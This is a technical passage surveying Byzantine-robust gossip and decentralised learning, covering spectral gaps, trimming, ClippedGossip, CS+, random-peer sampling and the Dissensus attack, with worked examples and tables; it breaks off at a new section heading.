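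Suppose four nodes form a ring and hold 0, 3, 6 and 3. Every node has two neighbours, so all the weights are 1/3. After one round, the first node holds (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2, the third holds (3 + 6 + 3)/3 = 4, and the other two still hold 3. The average is still 3, but the largest distance from it has fallen from 3 to 1, and after another round that distance is 1/3.

The average stays the same because any two neighbours give each other's values the same weight. But if three nodes in a line start with 0, 7 and 0, and each repeatedly takes the plain mean of its own value and its neighbours' values, they all converge to 3, although the starting average is 2.33. The middle node counts for too much because it has more neighbours.

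The same update can be written in terms of the differences between neighbours:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − s Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t))

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link and s is the size of the gossip step. For all nodes together, this becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − sLx(t), where L is the network's Laplacian matrix. If all links have weight 1, each diagonal entry of L is the number of neighbours that node has, and the two entries for each pair of linked nodes are −1. The rows for the ring are (2, −1, 0, −1), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (−1, 0, −1, 2). Multiplying L by the values 0, 3, 6 and 3 gives −6, 0, 6 and 0, and a step of s = 1/3 again leads to 2, 3, 4 and 3.

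### Algebraic connectivity and the spectral gap

The ring's values differ from their average by −3, 0, 3 and 0. L multiplies this pattern by 2, so 2 is an eigenvalue of L. A gossip round multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by 1 − sμ, so patterns with small eigenvalues fade slowly. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a connected network, μ2, is called its algebraic connectivity, and it is low when the network is easily cut in two. Gaucher and colleagues state that each round multiplies the squared distance from the average by at most 1 − sμ2, provided s is at most 1/μmax, where μmax is the largest eigenvalue.

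The spectral gap γ expresses this speed as a number between 0 and 1. The two main papers on robust gossip define it differently, although both measure it on the honest subgraph, which is the network without Byzantine nodes and their links. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) defines γ through the mixing weights, so that one round multiplies the distance from the average by at most 1 − γ. Gaucher and colleagues define it as μ2/μmax, which depends on the network and the relative weights of its links but not on the size of the gossip step.

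The two definitions of the gap agree if every node uses the step s = 1/μmax. In the ring, this step is 1/4 and halves the distances, so both gaps are 1/2. Metropolis weights reduce the distances to a third, which raises the gap defined by He and colleagues to 2/3 but leaves μ2/μmax at 1/2. He and colleagues also add the weight a node gives to Byzantine neighbours to the weight on its own value, which lowers their gap. With ten fully connected nodes, one of them Byzantine, and equal weights, their gap is 0.9, while μ2/μmax is 1.

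The table applies both definitions to networks without attackers. The last two columns assume Metropolis weights.

| Network | μ2 | μ2/μmax | Gap in He and colleagues | Rounds to cut differences tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes, fully connected | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Two groups of 10, joined by one link | 0.17 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 149 |
| Ring of 100 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 1,750 |

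### Learning by gossip

Decentralised stochastic gradient descent (SGD) combines gossip with training. Each node takes a gradient step on its own data and then averages the resulting model with those of its neighbours:

xᵢ(t+½) = xᵢ(t) − ηgᵢ(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t+½)

Here gᵢ is the node's gradient and η is the learning rate. Some versions average first and then subtract the gradient.

A sparse network slows training mostly when nodes have different data. In the best earlier analysis that He and colleagues cite, the number of steps needed to reduce the squared gradient to ε grows as σ²/(nε²) + ζ/(γε^{3/2}), plus two further terms. The first term comes from gradient noise, which the n nodes average out, and does not depend on the network. The second comes from the differences in data, and for the two groups of ten in the table it is about 65 times as large as in a fully connected network.

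Gossip has no protection against attackers. In *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) prove that one node can control everyone's result by never changing its value. If the learning rate falls to zero and the node's value can reach all the other nodes, directly or through neighbours, they all converge to that value. Yang and colleagues note that two such nodes with different values prevent agreement.

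Other nodes might notice a neighbour that never changes, but an attacker can also choose the result undetectably. Sundaram and Gharesifard show this for any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when all nodes are honest. The attacker works out which loss function would move the overall optimum to its target, then follows the protocol as if this were its own loss. It behaves exactly like an honest node with unusual data. If honest losses can be arbitrary, a robust algorithm must therefore sometimes miss the optimum even when nobody is attacking.

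### The first robust versions

Control theorists had already developed methods for sensors or robots to agree on a number despite faulty neighbours. Sundaram and Gharesifard added gradient steps to one of these methods. Each node discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest below its own. It then averages the rest with its own value and takes a gradient step. F is the maximum number of Byzantine neighbours each honest node may have, so a large network may contain many more than F attackers.

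If the network has enough links, honest nodes agree on a value between the lowest and highest of their individual optima. This guarantee is weak because if three honest nodes have an optimum of 0 and a fourth has an optimum of 9, any result from 0 to 9 satisfies it. The theory also covers only models with a single parameter.

*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) extended the approach to larger models by training one parameter at a time. For each parameter, every node repeatedly uses a trimmed mean to combine its neighbours' values with its own and takes a gradient step. Because each parameter's gradient depends on the other parameters, nodes cannot update them all at once. A model with 7,840 parameters, the size used in one of the paper's tests, needs at least 7,840 consecutive exchanges to update every parameter once.

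*BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) removed this bottleneck. Each node sends its whole model, takes the trimmed mean of each parameter in parallel, and subtracts the learning rate times its own gradient, so every parameter changes in every exchange.

Both methods require all nodes to draw their data from the same distribution. Trimming can discard honest values and keep malicious ones, so the nodes end up minimising a weighted average of the honest losses, with weights that the attackers can influence. With a shared distribution and enough examples at each node, every such average has nearly the same optimum. Otherwise, the attackers can influence how much each honest node's data affects the result.

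Even nodes with similar data may gain little from cooperating. Yang and colleagues report that ByRDiE's statistical error shrinks as a/√(MN), where M is the number of nodes and N is the number of examples at each. The factor a lies between 1 and √M, depending on the problem and the attack. When a = √M, the error is of the same order as if each node had trained alone.

### How many links trimming needs

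A node that drops the f highest and f lowest values it receives needs more than 2f neighbours to keep any of them. In the four-node ring, a node that prepares for one attacker would discard both neighbours' values and keep only its own. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, prove that every node needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links, on top of the usual requirement of more than 3f nodes. Their result covers all methods in which each node remembers only its current value and keeps it within the range of honest values.

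They also give an exact condition for such methods. It applies to every way of removing up to f nodes and dividing the rest into a left group, a right group and possibly a middle group. In each case, some node on the left must have at least f + 1 incoming links from the middle and right, or some node on the right must have at least f + 1 from the middle and left.

To see why, suppose neither is true, and every node on the left holds 0 while every node on the right holds 1. The removed nodes are Byzantine and send −1 to the left and 2 to the right. A node on the left receives values above 0 from at most f honest neighbours. It cannot tell whether the attackers are these neighbours or those that sent −1, so the only safe value is 0. By the same reasoning, nodes on the right must stay at 1, so the two groups never agree.

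Control theorists often use a simpler condition. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), trimming works in every (2f + 1)-robust network but fails in some 2f-robust ones. The condition is not always necessary. With f = 1, a fully connected network needs five nodes to meet it, but trimming already works with four. Weaker conditions are enough if attackers cannot send different values to different neighbours, for example because they broadcast by radio to all of them at once.

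A network with many links can still lack this kind of robustness. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes two equal groups in which each node is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. With groups of ten, every node has ten neighbours, and cutting the network in two would require removing ten nodes. Plain gossip with Metropolis weights would reduce differences tenfold in 12 rounds. But if one group holds 0 and the other holds 1, every node that trims one value at each end discards its partner's value, so the groups never agree, even without an attacker.

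Random networks rarely have this structure. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as links are added to a large random network, it becomes r-robust at about the same point as every node has at least r neighbours. For 1,000 nodes and r = 3, their formula gives an average of about 11 neighbours per node. Checking a given network is much harder, because the number of possible pairs of groups grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known efficient method works for every network. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) instead designs networks that achieve maximum robustness with as few links as possible.

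ByRDiE and BRIDGE use a related condition. After removing all b Byzantine nodes and up to b other incoming links to each honest node, there must be at least b + 1 nodes from which information can reach all the others. Yang and Bajwa describe this requirement as stringent but apparently unavoidable when nodes filter only their neighbours' values.

Early experiments used dense networks and similar data across nodes. Yang and colleagues tested 20 nodes on handwritten digits. Each pair of nodes had a 50% chance of being linked, and every node had at least nine neighbours. Two Byzantine nodes sent random numbers between −1 and 0. Plain decentralised gradient descent failed, but ByRDiE, BRIDGE and versions of BRIDGE with other rules, such as the median, performed about as well as they had without attackers.

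He and colleagues later tested a much sparser network, a ring of five honest nodes with similar data. When each node had two Byzantine neighbours, honest models still outnumbered Byzantine ones three to two, counting the node's own, and the trimmed mean and geometric median withstood some attacks. Adding a third Byzantine neighbour to one node removed its honest majority, and both rules then failed across the whole ring under every attack tested.

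### The dumbbell experiment

A "dumbbell" network consists of two cliques, groups in which every node is linked to every other, joined by a single link. He and colleagues used ten nodes in each clique and no attackers. Clique A had images of the digits 0 to 4, and clique B had images of the digits 5 to 9. They compare the network to continents that have dense networks but only an undersea cable between them.

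Clique A can learn the digits 5 to 9 only through the link. Its node on the link receives nine models from its own clique and one from the other, which looks unusual because it was trained on different data. The trimmed mean and the geometric median effectively discard that model, as does MOZI, which selects the neighbours' models closest to the node's own and keeps those that perform at least as well on its data. With all three rules, clique A's average model reached only about 50% accuracy, as expected from a model that can recognise five of the ten digits. Plain gossip did much better, as did the paper's own method, clipped gossip, which scales down an unusual model's difference from the node's own instead of discarding the model.

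When both cliques had images of all ten digits, every method reached high accuracy, but cliques can fail to agree on a model even when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, where the cliques also had similar data, the geometric median and trimmed mean produced models whose average within each clique had over 80% accuracy, while the average of all 20 models had below 30%. The cliques had learned different solutions, so averaging their parameters produced a poor model, as McMahan and colleagues had found for networks with different starting points.

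He and colleagues then tried two remedies on the digits:

| Change | Effect on the median-type rules and MOZI |
|---|---|
| Bucketing in groups of two | Trimmed mean rises above 50% but stays behind clipped gossip; geometric median gains 1 point; MOZI hardly changes |
| One extra random link between the cliques | All three stay at 50% |
| Both together | All three rise above 50% |

Bucketing averages the outside model with one from inside the clique, which halves its distance from the others, so more of its parameters fall within the range that the trimmed mean keeps. The extra link raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which cuts the number of rounds gossip needs to reduce differences tenfold from 149 to about 80. Plain and clipped gossip converged faster, but the extra link alone did not help the other rules, because an outside model was still outnumbered at any node that received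 it.

Median-type rules can work well on some sparse networks. He and colleagues also tested a grid of nine honest nodes whose edges wrap around (spectral gap 0.131) and a random "small-world" network of ten (spectral gap 0.084), each with two attackers and uneven data. The geometric median performed very well on both, second only to clipped gossip.

### Two worlds that look the same

He and colleagues prove that no rule can always recover the correct average across a bottleneck if a Byzantine node sits there. In one example, a single link joins two honest cliques of equal size, A and B, and one Byzantine node has one link to each clique. Clique A therefore has two links to the outside, called left and right. Every node in A holds 0.

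In the first world, the left link leads to clique B, where everyone also holds 0. The right link leads to the Byzantine node, which pretends to belong to a third clique whose members all hold 1. It invents these members and simulates all their messages. The correct average of the honest values is 0.

In the second world, the right link leads to clique B, where every node now holds 1. The Byzantine node is at the end of the left link and simulates a clique of zeros. The correct average is 0.5.

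Clique A receives the same messages in both worlds, which appear to come from a clique of zeros on the left and a clique of ones on the right, so it must give the same answer in both. If it answers 0, it is wrong by 0.5 in the second world. The best compromise is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in each. More rounds of communication do not help, because the Byzantine node can continue the simulation for as long as necessary.

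With ten nodes in each clique, the attacker is one of 21 nodes and controls two of 93 links. With 100 nodes in each, it is one of 201 and controls two of 9,903 links. The unavoidable error is just as large in both cases, so a limit on the share of Byzantine nodes, such as one third, cannot guarantee a correct average on a sparse network.

The proof requires that one node can invent a whole clique. If all nodes had registered identities and signed their messages, the attacker could not produce valid signatures for the invented members. But every node would then have to know every other node's identity, which He et al. consider impossible on general networks.

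## Clipped gossip and the limit set by network connectivity

Median-type rules discard a neighbour's model when it looks unusual, so they can block the only link to another part of the network. Clipped gossip uses every neighbour's model but limits how much each one can change a node's own model. This lets honest information cross a narrow link, but it also gives attackers a small influence in every round. The honest nodes can withstand that influence only if they are well enough connected to each other.

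### Limiting each neighbour's influence

In ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues proposed, node i computes the difference between each neighbour's model and its own. It shortens every difference longer than a radius τᵢ, then adds the results to its own model with the usual mixing weights:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), τᵢ)

clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖)

Clipping changes a difference's length but not its direction. In training, each node takes a gradient step with local momentum and then runs this exchange.

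Suppose a node holds 0 and gives a weight of 1/5 to itself and to each of its four neighbours. Three honest neighbours hold 1, 1 and 2, and a Byzantine one sends −1,000. Plain gossip moves the node to −199.2. Clipped gossip with a radius of 2 shrinks the attacker's difference from the node's value to −2, so the node moves to (1 + 1 + 2 − 2)/5 = 0.4. It would have moved to 0.8 without the attacker's message. The attacker can't move the node by more than 0.4 in one round, however extreme its message.

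A larger radius would give the attacker more influence, while a smaller one would also shorten the honest differences and slow agreement. He and colleagues' theory balances the two effects with this radius:

τᵢ² = (1/δᵢ) · Σ Wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the honest neighbours j

Here δᵢ is the total weight that node i gives to Byzantine neighbours. In the example, the radius is √6, or about 2.45. If node i has no Byzantine neighbours, the radius is infinite and the method becomes plain gossip.

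El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) point out in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* that no node can compute this radius, because doing so requires knowing which neighbours are honest. If the node in the example included the attacker's −1,000 in the sum, its radius would be about 1,000 and would hardly protect it.

The experiments by He and colleagues therefore estimate the radius from a node's closest neighbours. In the version that Gaucher and colleagues later tested, a node with three honest neighbours uses the three models nearest to its own. With equal weights, an attacker can't raise this radius above the theoretical one, because the three smallest differences never add up to more than the three honest ones. But it can lower the radius, for example by sending the node's own value back. The three smallest differences are then 0, 1 and 1, the radius falls to 1.41, and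 the node clips the honest neighbour that holds 2. He and colleagues report that small changes in the radius hardly affected training, but their theorems don't cover the estimated radius.

### How poor connectivity multiplies the error

Let δ be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours at any honest node, and γ the spectral gap as He and colleagues define it. With the theoretical radius, one round multiplies the typical distance from the honest average by at most 1 − γ + c√δ, where c is a constant. The theorem therefore guarantees that this distance shrinks only if γ is greater than c√δ. Over a long training run, the squared gradient falls to order δζ²/γ², provided δ is at most of order γ².

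In a fully connected, or complete, network, γ is 1 and the error has the same order as with a trusted server. In the dumbbell network, 1/γ² is about 4,200. Adding one random link lowers this factor to about 1,200, but the theorem's guarantee is still weak. A Byzantine neighbour in one of the cliques has a weight of about 0.08, so even with the extra link the condition holds only if c is below about 0.1.

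He and colleagues tested how well the ratio δ/γ² predicts the damage when nodes only have to average their values. ClippedGossip's error rose almost in proportion to this ratio, and neither δ nor 1/γ² alone explained it. The trimmed mean and the median had large errors even with few attackers and good connectivity.

The paper gives a spectral gap of 0.35 and a Byzantine weight of 10% as an example of a safe setting. This setting is safe only if c is below 1.11, but Gaucher and colleagues describe the constant in this condition as large.

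### Robust Gossip and the CS+ threshold

Gaucher and colleagues separated the gossip step from the rule that protects it. In their framework, Robust Gossip, each node applies a rule F to the differences from its neighbours and takes a step of size s:

xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ − s · F(differences xᵢ − xⱼ, with link weights wᵢⱼ)

If F is the plain weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip. A robust F has to stay close to the sum over the honest neighbours, without knowing who they are. Let b be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours beside any honest node. If every link has weight 1, b is simply the largest number of Byzantine neighbours. F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if, for any differences zⱼ and every set S of neighbours that leaves out a total weight of at most b,

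‖F − Σ_{j∈S} wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρb · Σ_{j∈S} wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²

A lower ρ means a better rule. The inequality resembles the (f, κ) guarantee for a single server, except that the right side measures how far honest neighbours are from the node instead of from their own average. If all honest neighbours agree with the node, the right side is zero and attackers can't move the node.

Gaucher and colleagues' own rule, CS+, adds up the clipped differences and can be used without knowing who is honest. It lowers the radius until the differences at least that long have a total weight of 2b. With unit weights, the radius is the length of the 2b-th longest difference. In the example with b = 1, the lengths are 1,000, 2, 1 and 1, so the radius is 2.

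The proof depends on the factor of two. Attackers account for at most b of the clipped weight, so honest neighbours account for at least b. The attackers can add an error of at most bτ, which is no more than the length left in the clipped honest differences. Clipping adds a second error, which is at most the length it removes from those differences. Together, the two errors are therefore at most the full length of the clipped honest differences, whose weight is at most 2b, which gives ρ = 2. A node that could clip exactly b of honest weight would achieve ρ = 1, but it would again need to know which neighbours are honest.

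Trimming, which drops the longest differences up to a weight of b, has a proven ρ of only 4. Suppose the attacker in the example sends −1.9 instead of −1,000. Trimming drops the honest neighbour at 2, whose difference is the longest, and keeps the attacker's value. The remaining values add up to 0.1, while the honest values add up to 4. CS+ shortens the 2 to 1.9 and gets a sum of 2, so its error is about half as large.

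On a complete network, this kind of trimming is the same as MoNNA's nearest-neighbour averaging. The new analysis guarantees progress with more than 9f nodes if all messages arrive. The original theorem for one exchange per step required 11f nodes, but it also allowed for delays.

With unit weights, the step size s must be at most 1/μmax, which depends on the whole network. With Metropolis weights, nodes can use a step size of 1/2 and need to know only how many neighbours they and their neighbours have. A Byzantine node might lie about its number of neighbours, but its weight at an honest node with d neighbours can't exceed 1/(d + 1).

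### Agreement at the cost of drift

As with MoNNA, every exchange reduces the honest nodes' disagreement but lets attackers shift their average. Write q for 2ρb/μ2, where μ2 is the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph, and γ for μ2/μmax. If q is below 1 and the step is 1/μmax, Gaucher and colleagues prove that one round

- multiplies the variance of the honest models by at most 1 − γ(1 − q), and
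- shifts their average by a squared distance of at most γq times the variance before the round.

Repeated rounds reduce the variance to zero, but the shifts add up. The squared distance between the final average and the original one is at most

4q/(γ(1 − q)²) × the initial variance

With 40 fully connected honest nodes and one attacker, CS+ has q = 4/40 = 0.1 and γ = 1, so the accumulated drift is at most 0.4/0.81, or 0.49 of the initial variance. Without a simplification of a sum in the last step of the proof, the bound is 0.21. After a single round, the honest models' average squared distance from the original average is at most 0.1 of the initial variance. Further rounds bring the models closer together but weaken this guarantee.

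With five attackers, q is 0.5 and the bound on drift rises to 8 times the initial variance. The honest nodes will still agree, but the value they agree on may be farther from their original average than their starting values typically were.

The same choice arises in training, when setting the number of exchanges per gradient step. With roughly 1/(γ(1 − q)) exchanges, the lasting error is of order qζ²/(γ(1 − q)²). Since q contains μ2, and μ2 equals γμmax, this error grows as 1/γ² on poorly connected networks, as ClippedGossip's does. With one exchange per gradient step, the bound is of order ζ²/(γ²(1 − q)²). This bound does not vanish even without attackers, so it is probably loose.

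In later work, Gaucher and colleagues' *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2026) derives an algorithm from the dual form of the problem, which assigns variables to links instead of nodes, but it proves convergence only for averaging. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) studies nodes that combine rankings, such as votes. It defines breakdown as the smallest fraction of corrupted votes that can shift the result by a given distance, and proves that resilience by this measure improves exponentially with the number of gossip rounds. In Robust Gossip, by contrast, more rounds also give Byzantine nodes more chances to shift the average.

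### Three groups that cannot make progress

A better rule could reduce ρ, but every rule has a limit. Gaucher and colleagues prove that whenever 2b is at least μ2, there is a network with these values of b and μ2 on which no algorithm can guarantee to bring the honest models closer to their original average.

The proof replaces Alice, Bob and Carol from the three-peer argument with three groups of m nodes each. Each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to k nodes in each of the other groups. One group is Byzantine, but the honest nodes aren't told which one.

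Suppose A and B are the honest groups, with A holding 0 and B holding 1. The Byzantine group C equivocates as Carol did, by repeating each group's own value back to it. Neither honest group can rule out that the other is the Byzantine one, so both must keep their values and never get closer to the correct average of 0.5.

With unit weights, every honest node has k Byzantine neighbours, and the honest subgraph has μ2 = 2k, which equals 2b. The size of the groups does not matter. If m is 100 and k is 1, each honest node has 100 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour, but the groups still can't make progress. The argument relies on equivocation, so it does not apply if nodes can sign their messages and compare them.

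The theorem concerns the class of all networks with given values of b and μ2, so some networks in the class may still work once 2b reaches μ2, and a guarantee based on other properties might allow more attackers on particular networks. One example is a chain that starts with five fully linked nodes, where every later node has links to the three before it. The chain is 3-robust at any length, so trimming leads to agreement if each honest node has at most one Byzantine neighbour, even though μ2 approaches zero as the chain grows. But the nodes may agree on a value far from their average, which would not meet Gaucher and colleagues' criterion.

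### Comparing the conditions

Robust Gossip makes progress if 2ρb < μ2. For CS+, which has ρ = 2, this condition is 4b < μ2. Trimming has ρ = 4, and Gaucher and colleagues prove the same value for ClippedGossip with its theoretical radius, so the condition for both is 8b < μ2. The original analysis by He and colleagues required b to be at most of order γμ2, which is far stricter on large sparse networks.

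Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, proposed iterative outlier scissor (IOS). Each node computes the weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models, then drops the neighbour's model farthest from that average. It repeats this as many times as it expects to have Byzantine neighbours, then averages the remaining models. The analysis requires the weight that a node might discard to be below one third. To guarantee agreement, it also requires the error from each exchange to become much smaller as the number h of honest nodes grows. Gaucher and colleagues summarise this second condition as 8b√h ≤ μ2.

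In a complete network with unit weights, μ2 equals h and every honest node has all f attackers as neighbours. The limit 2b < μ2 then becomes 2f < h, so fewer than one third of all nodes may be Byzantine, as in the classical result. For CS+, the limit becomes 4f < h, so fewer than one fifth of all nodes may be Byzantine. The last two columns of the table give the largest b that each condition allows in two networks. The first has 100 fully connected honest nodes. The second has two honest groups of 13, and each node has eight links to the other group (μ2 = 16).

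| Method | Condition | Byzantine share, complete network | b, 100 honest nodes | b, two groups of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | 2b < μ2 | Below 1/3 | 49 | 7 |
| CS+ | 4b < μ2 | Below 1/5 | 24 | 3 |
| Trimming | 8b < μ2 | Below 1/9 | 12 | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, theoretical radius | 8b < μ2 | Below 1/9 | 12 | 1 |
| IOS | 8b√h ≤ μ2 | About 1/(8√h) | 1 | 0 |

The summary of IOS is too favorable, because with the constants that Wu and colleagues state, the theorem covers a single attacker in a complete network only if there are more than 9,200 honest nodes.

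These conditions assume that all honest messages arrive. If a node proceeds without messages of total weight up to b, the proven ρ at most doubles. The condition for CS+ then becomes 8b < μ2, which in a complete network means that fewer than one ninth of the nodes can be malicious. A refined proof relaxes this condition to about 6.8b < μ2.

IOS worked much better in practice than its theorem suggests. Wu and colleagues tested it with 20 honest nodes, in a random network where each pair had a 70% chance of a link and each node held images of only one digit. It performed well with up to six Byzantine nodes. They also compared several rules on a dense network of ten honest and two Byzantine nodes, again with one digit per node:

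| Rule | No attack | Reversed signs | Isolation | *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOS | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| ClippedGossip, fixed radius | 91.7% | 49.0% | 86.1% | 91.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7% | 72.0% | 58.5% | 77.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 77.6% | 74.6% | 33.4% | 82.0% |

In the isolation attack, Byzantine nodes send messages that cancel the honest neighbours' influence in a plain average, so each node trains alone. The trimmed mean is vulnerable because it already discards many honest values. Reversed signs did the most damage to clipping, which limits a message's length but keeps its direction. ClippedGossip was the best of the four against *A Little Is Enough*. Wu and colleagues gave it one fixed radius for the whole run instead of the adaptive rule, which may have disadvantaged it.

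In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues tested IOS, ClippedGossip, trimming and CS+ on the two groups of 13, using handwritten digits. CS+ was highly resilient, while the other three were vulnerable to an attack designed to push the two groups apart. Each training experiment used only one random seed, but the averaging tests used six and also supported the theory's ranking of the methods.

### From a ring to a complete network

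For 12 honest nodes with unit weights, μ2 is 12 in a complete network but only 0.27 in a ring. The limit allows a Byzantine neighbour only if μ2 is above 2, so it gives the ring no guarantee against even one attacker.

CS+ fails on the ring. Suppose six consecutive nodes hold 0, the other six hold 1, and each honest node also has one Byzantine neighbour that repeats the node's own value. A node at the boundary differs from its three neighbours by 1, 0 and 0. The second-largest difference is 0, so CS+ sets the radius to 0 and the node keeps its value. All the other nodes already agree with their neighbours, so no value ever changes. CS+ would block the dumbbell's single link in the same way once each clique agreed internally.

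Adding links to the next-nearest nodes on the ring gradually restores the guarantees:

| Honest neighbours per node | μ2 | Byzantine neighbours below the limit | Byzantine neighbours CS+ can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.27 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 (complete) | 12 | 5 | 2 |

CS+ has no guarantee on this network, even though a node has six honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour. A local honest majority does not ensure that information travels easily between distant parts of the ring.

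### Adding random links

He and colleagues recommend adding random links to a network. These help more than links to nearby nodes because they shorten the routes between distant parts. In a ring of 1,000 honest nodes, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours, μ2 is only 0.004. If each node has 12 random links instead, μ2 is usually about 5.4 and stays near that value as the network grows. For d random links per node, μ2 is close to d − 2√(d − 1). With the 12 random links, CS+ could withstand one Byzantine neighbour per honest node, using the same number of links as the ring.

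A few extra links cannot repair a severe bottleneck. With E links between two honest groups of ten nodes, μ2 is at most E/5. The groups therefore need more than 10 links before the limit allows one Byzantine neighbour per node, and more than 20 before CS+ has a guarantee.

Network designers can aim for r-robustness instead of a high μ2. *On Balancing Sparsity with Reliable Connectivity in Distributed Network Design* (2025) studies networks in which each node picks K others at random, and how large K must be to make the network r-robust with high probability.

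### Fresh random peers in every round

If every node can reach every other, nodes don't need to keep the same neighbours. In El Mrini and colleagues' method, Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), a node takes a gradient step with local momentum, requests the models of s random peers and combines them with its own using a robust aggregation rule. The node picks new peers every round, so a sample with many attackers does harm in only one round.

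Nodes must request models instead of accepting whatever others send. If senders chose the recipients, every Byzantine node could send its model to all honest nodes in every round. With requests, a Byzantine node can influence only the nodes that happen to request its model.

The danger is that some node, in some round, draws a Byzantine majority. El Mrini and colleagues prove that the sample size needed to avoid this grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. If φ is the Byzantine share, T the number of rounds, h the number of honest nodes and p the desired probability of success, it is enough that

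s ≥ max{1/(½ − φ)², 3/φ} · ln(4Th/(1 − p)) + 2

For 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, 200 rounds and a 99% chance of success, the formula gives a cautious requirement of 683 peers. In simulations, El Mrini and colleagues found that 30 peers were enough to keep an honest majority in every sample. A direct calculation broadly agrees, giving a risk of about 6% that at least one of the 18 million samples has a Byzantine majority. With 30 peers, each round takes three million model transfers, compared with almost ten billion if every node contacted every other.

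Small samples raise the share of attackers that the aggregation rule must withstand. In one test on handwritten digits, 10 of 100 nodes were Byzantine and each node sampled 15 peers. Over 200 rounds, the worst sample was likely to contain up to seven attackers, or 44% of the 16 models including the node's own. Training still reached very high accuracy under three attacks. On CIFAR-10, with three Byzantine nodes among 20, sampling six peers gave almost 75% accuracy, as good as contacting all 19. With the same number of links, RPEL was more robust than methods that use a fixed random network, especially when each node had few neighbours.

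In theory, the lasting error is of order ζ²(f̂ + 1)/(s + 1), where f̂ is the largest number of attackers in any sample. This expression does not contain the spectral gap, because fresh samples quickly mix information from the whole network. But El Mrini and colleagues give a strict condition for convergence, κ + 1/ĥ < 1/6, where κ is the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient and ĥ = s + 1 − f̂ is the smallest number of honest models in a sample. Since κ can't be lower than f̂/(s + 1 − 2f̂), attackers must make up less than one eighth of every sample. None of the experiments above met this condition. In the network of 100,000 nodes, meeting it would take samples of several thousand peers instead of 30.

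RPEL also assumes that nodes keep a common clock and can choose evenly among all participants. Sensors with a short radio range can't choose this way. In large open networks, nodes don't have a full list of participants, so they learn about one another by exchanging identifiers of peers they know. Attackers can distort this exchange by promoting their own identifiers. *AUPE* (2026) gives the example of the eclipse attack on Bitcoin, in which Byzantine nodes take over all of an honest node's connections. BASALT, a protocol designed to resist such manipulation, becomes less effective once more than 20% of nodes are Byzantine.

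*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) combines protected sampling with robust learning. Each node remembers the identifiers it has met, which makes it harder for attackers to crowd out honest peers over time. Each node also estimates how many Byzantine nodes are present and adjusts its filter accordingly. Belal and colleagues report that training converged with up to 30% Byzantine nodes, on networks up to nine times sparser than current theory requires.

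Even moderate manipulation of the sampling can undo RPEL's protection. If the attackers in the network of 100,000 nodes raised their share of the samples from 10% to 20%, about five honest nodes each round would draw a Byzantine majority among their 30 sampled peers.

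## Attacks through network position and defences based on a node's own model

A malicious peer can send a different model to each neighbour and receives each neighbour's individual model, whereas a malicious client that reports to a server sends one update per round and receives one combined model. An attacker can also gain by choosing which nodes to compromise, because nodes have different neighbours. Researchers have designed attacks that use these advantages, and defences in which each node checks incoming models against its own.

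### Pushing neighbours apart

He and colleagues introduced the Dissensus attack, which tries to stop honest nodes from agreeing, in the same paper as ClippedGossip. For each honest neighbour i, the attacker adds up the differences between that node's model and those of its honest neighbours:

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The attacker then sends node i the model xᵢ + ζᵢaᵢ, where ζᵢ sets the strength of the attack. In ordinary gossip, honest neighbours pull node i in the direction −aᵢ, so the attacker pulls it the opposite way. For example, if a node holds 0, its three honest neighbours hold 1, 1 and 2, and every link has weight 1, then aᵢ = (0 − 1) + (0 − 1) + (0 − 2) = −4. If the attacker sends −4, it cancels the neighbours' influence and the node stays at 0. If it sends −8, the node moves away from its neighbours.

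Gaucher and colleagues derive the formula from a measure of disagreement, the sum of wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the honest links. For small gossip steps, the Dissensus direction increases this sum the most in the next exchange.

An attacker also has to choose the strength of the attack carefully. If the message is too extreme, a trimming rule removes it and the attack has no effect, which makes the defence look better than it is. In their tests, Gaucher and colleagues therefore searched for the strength that caused the largest error at each node.

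### Pushing along the weakest cut

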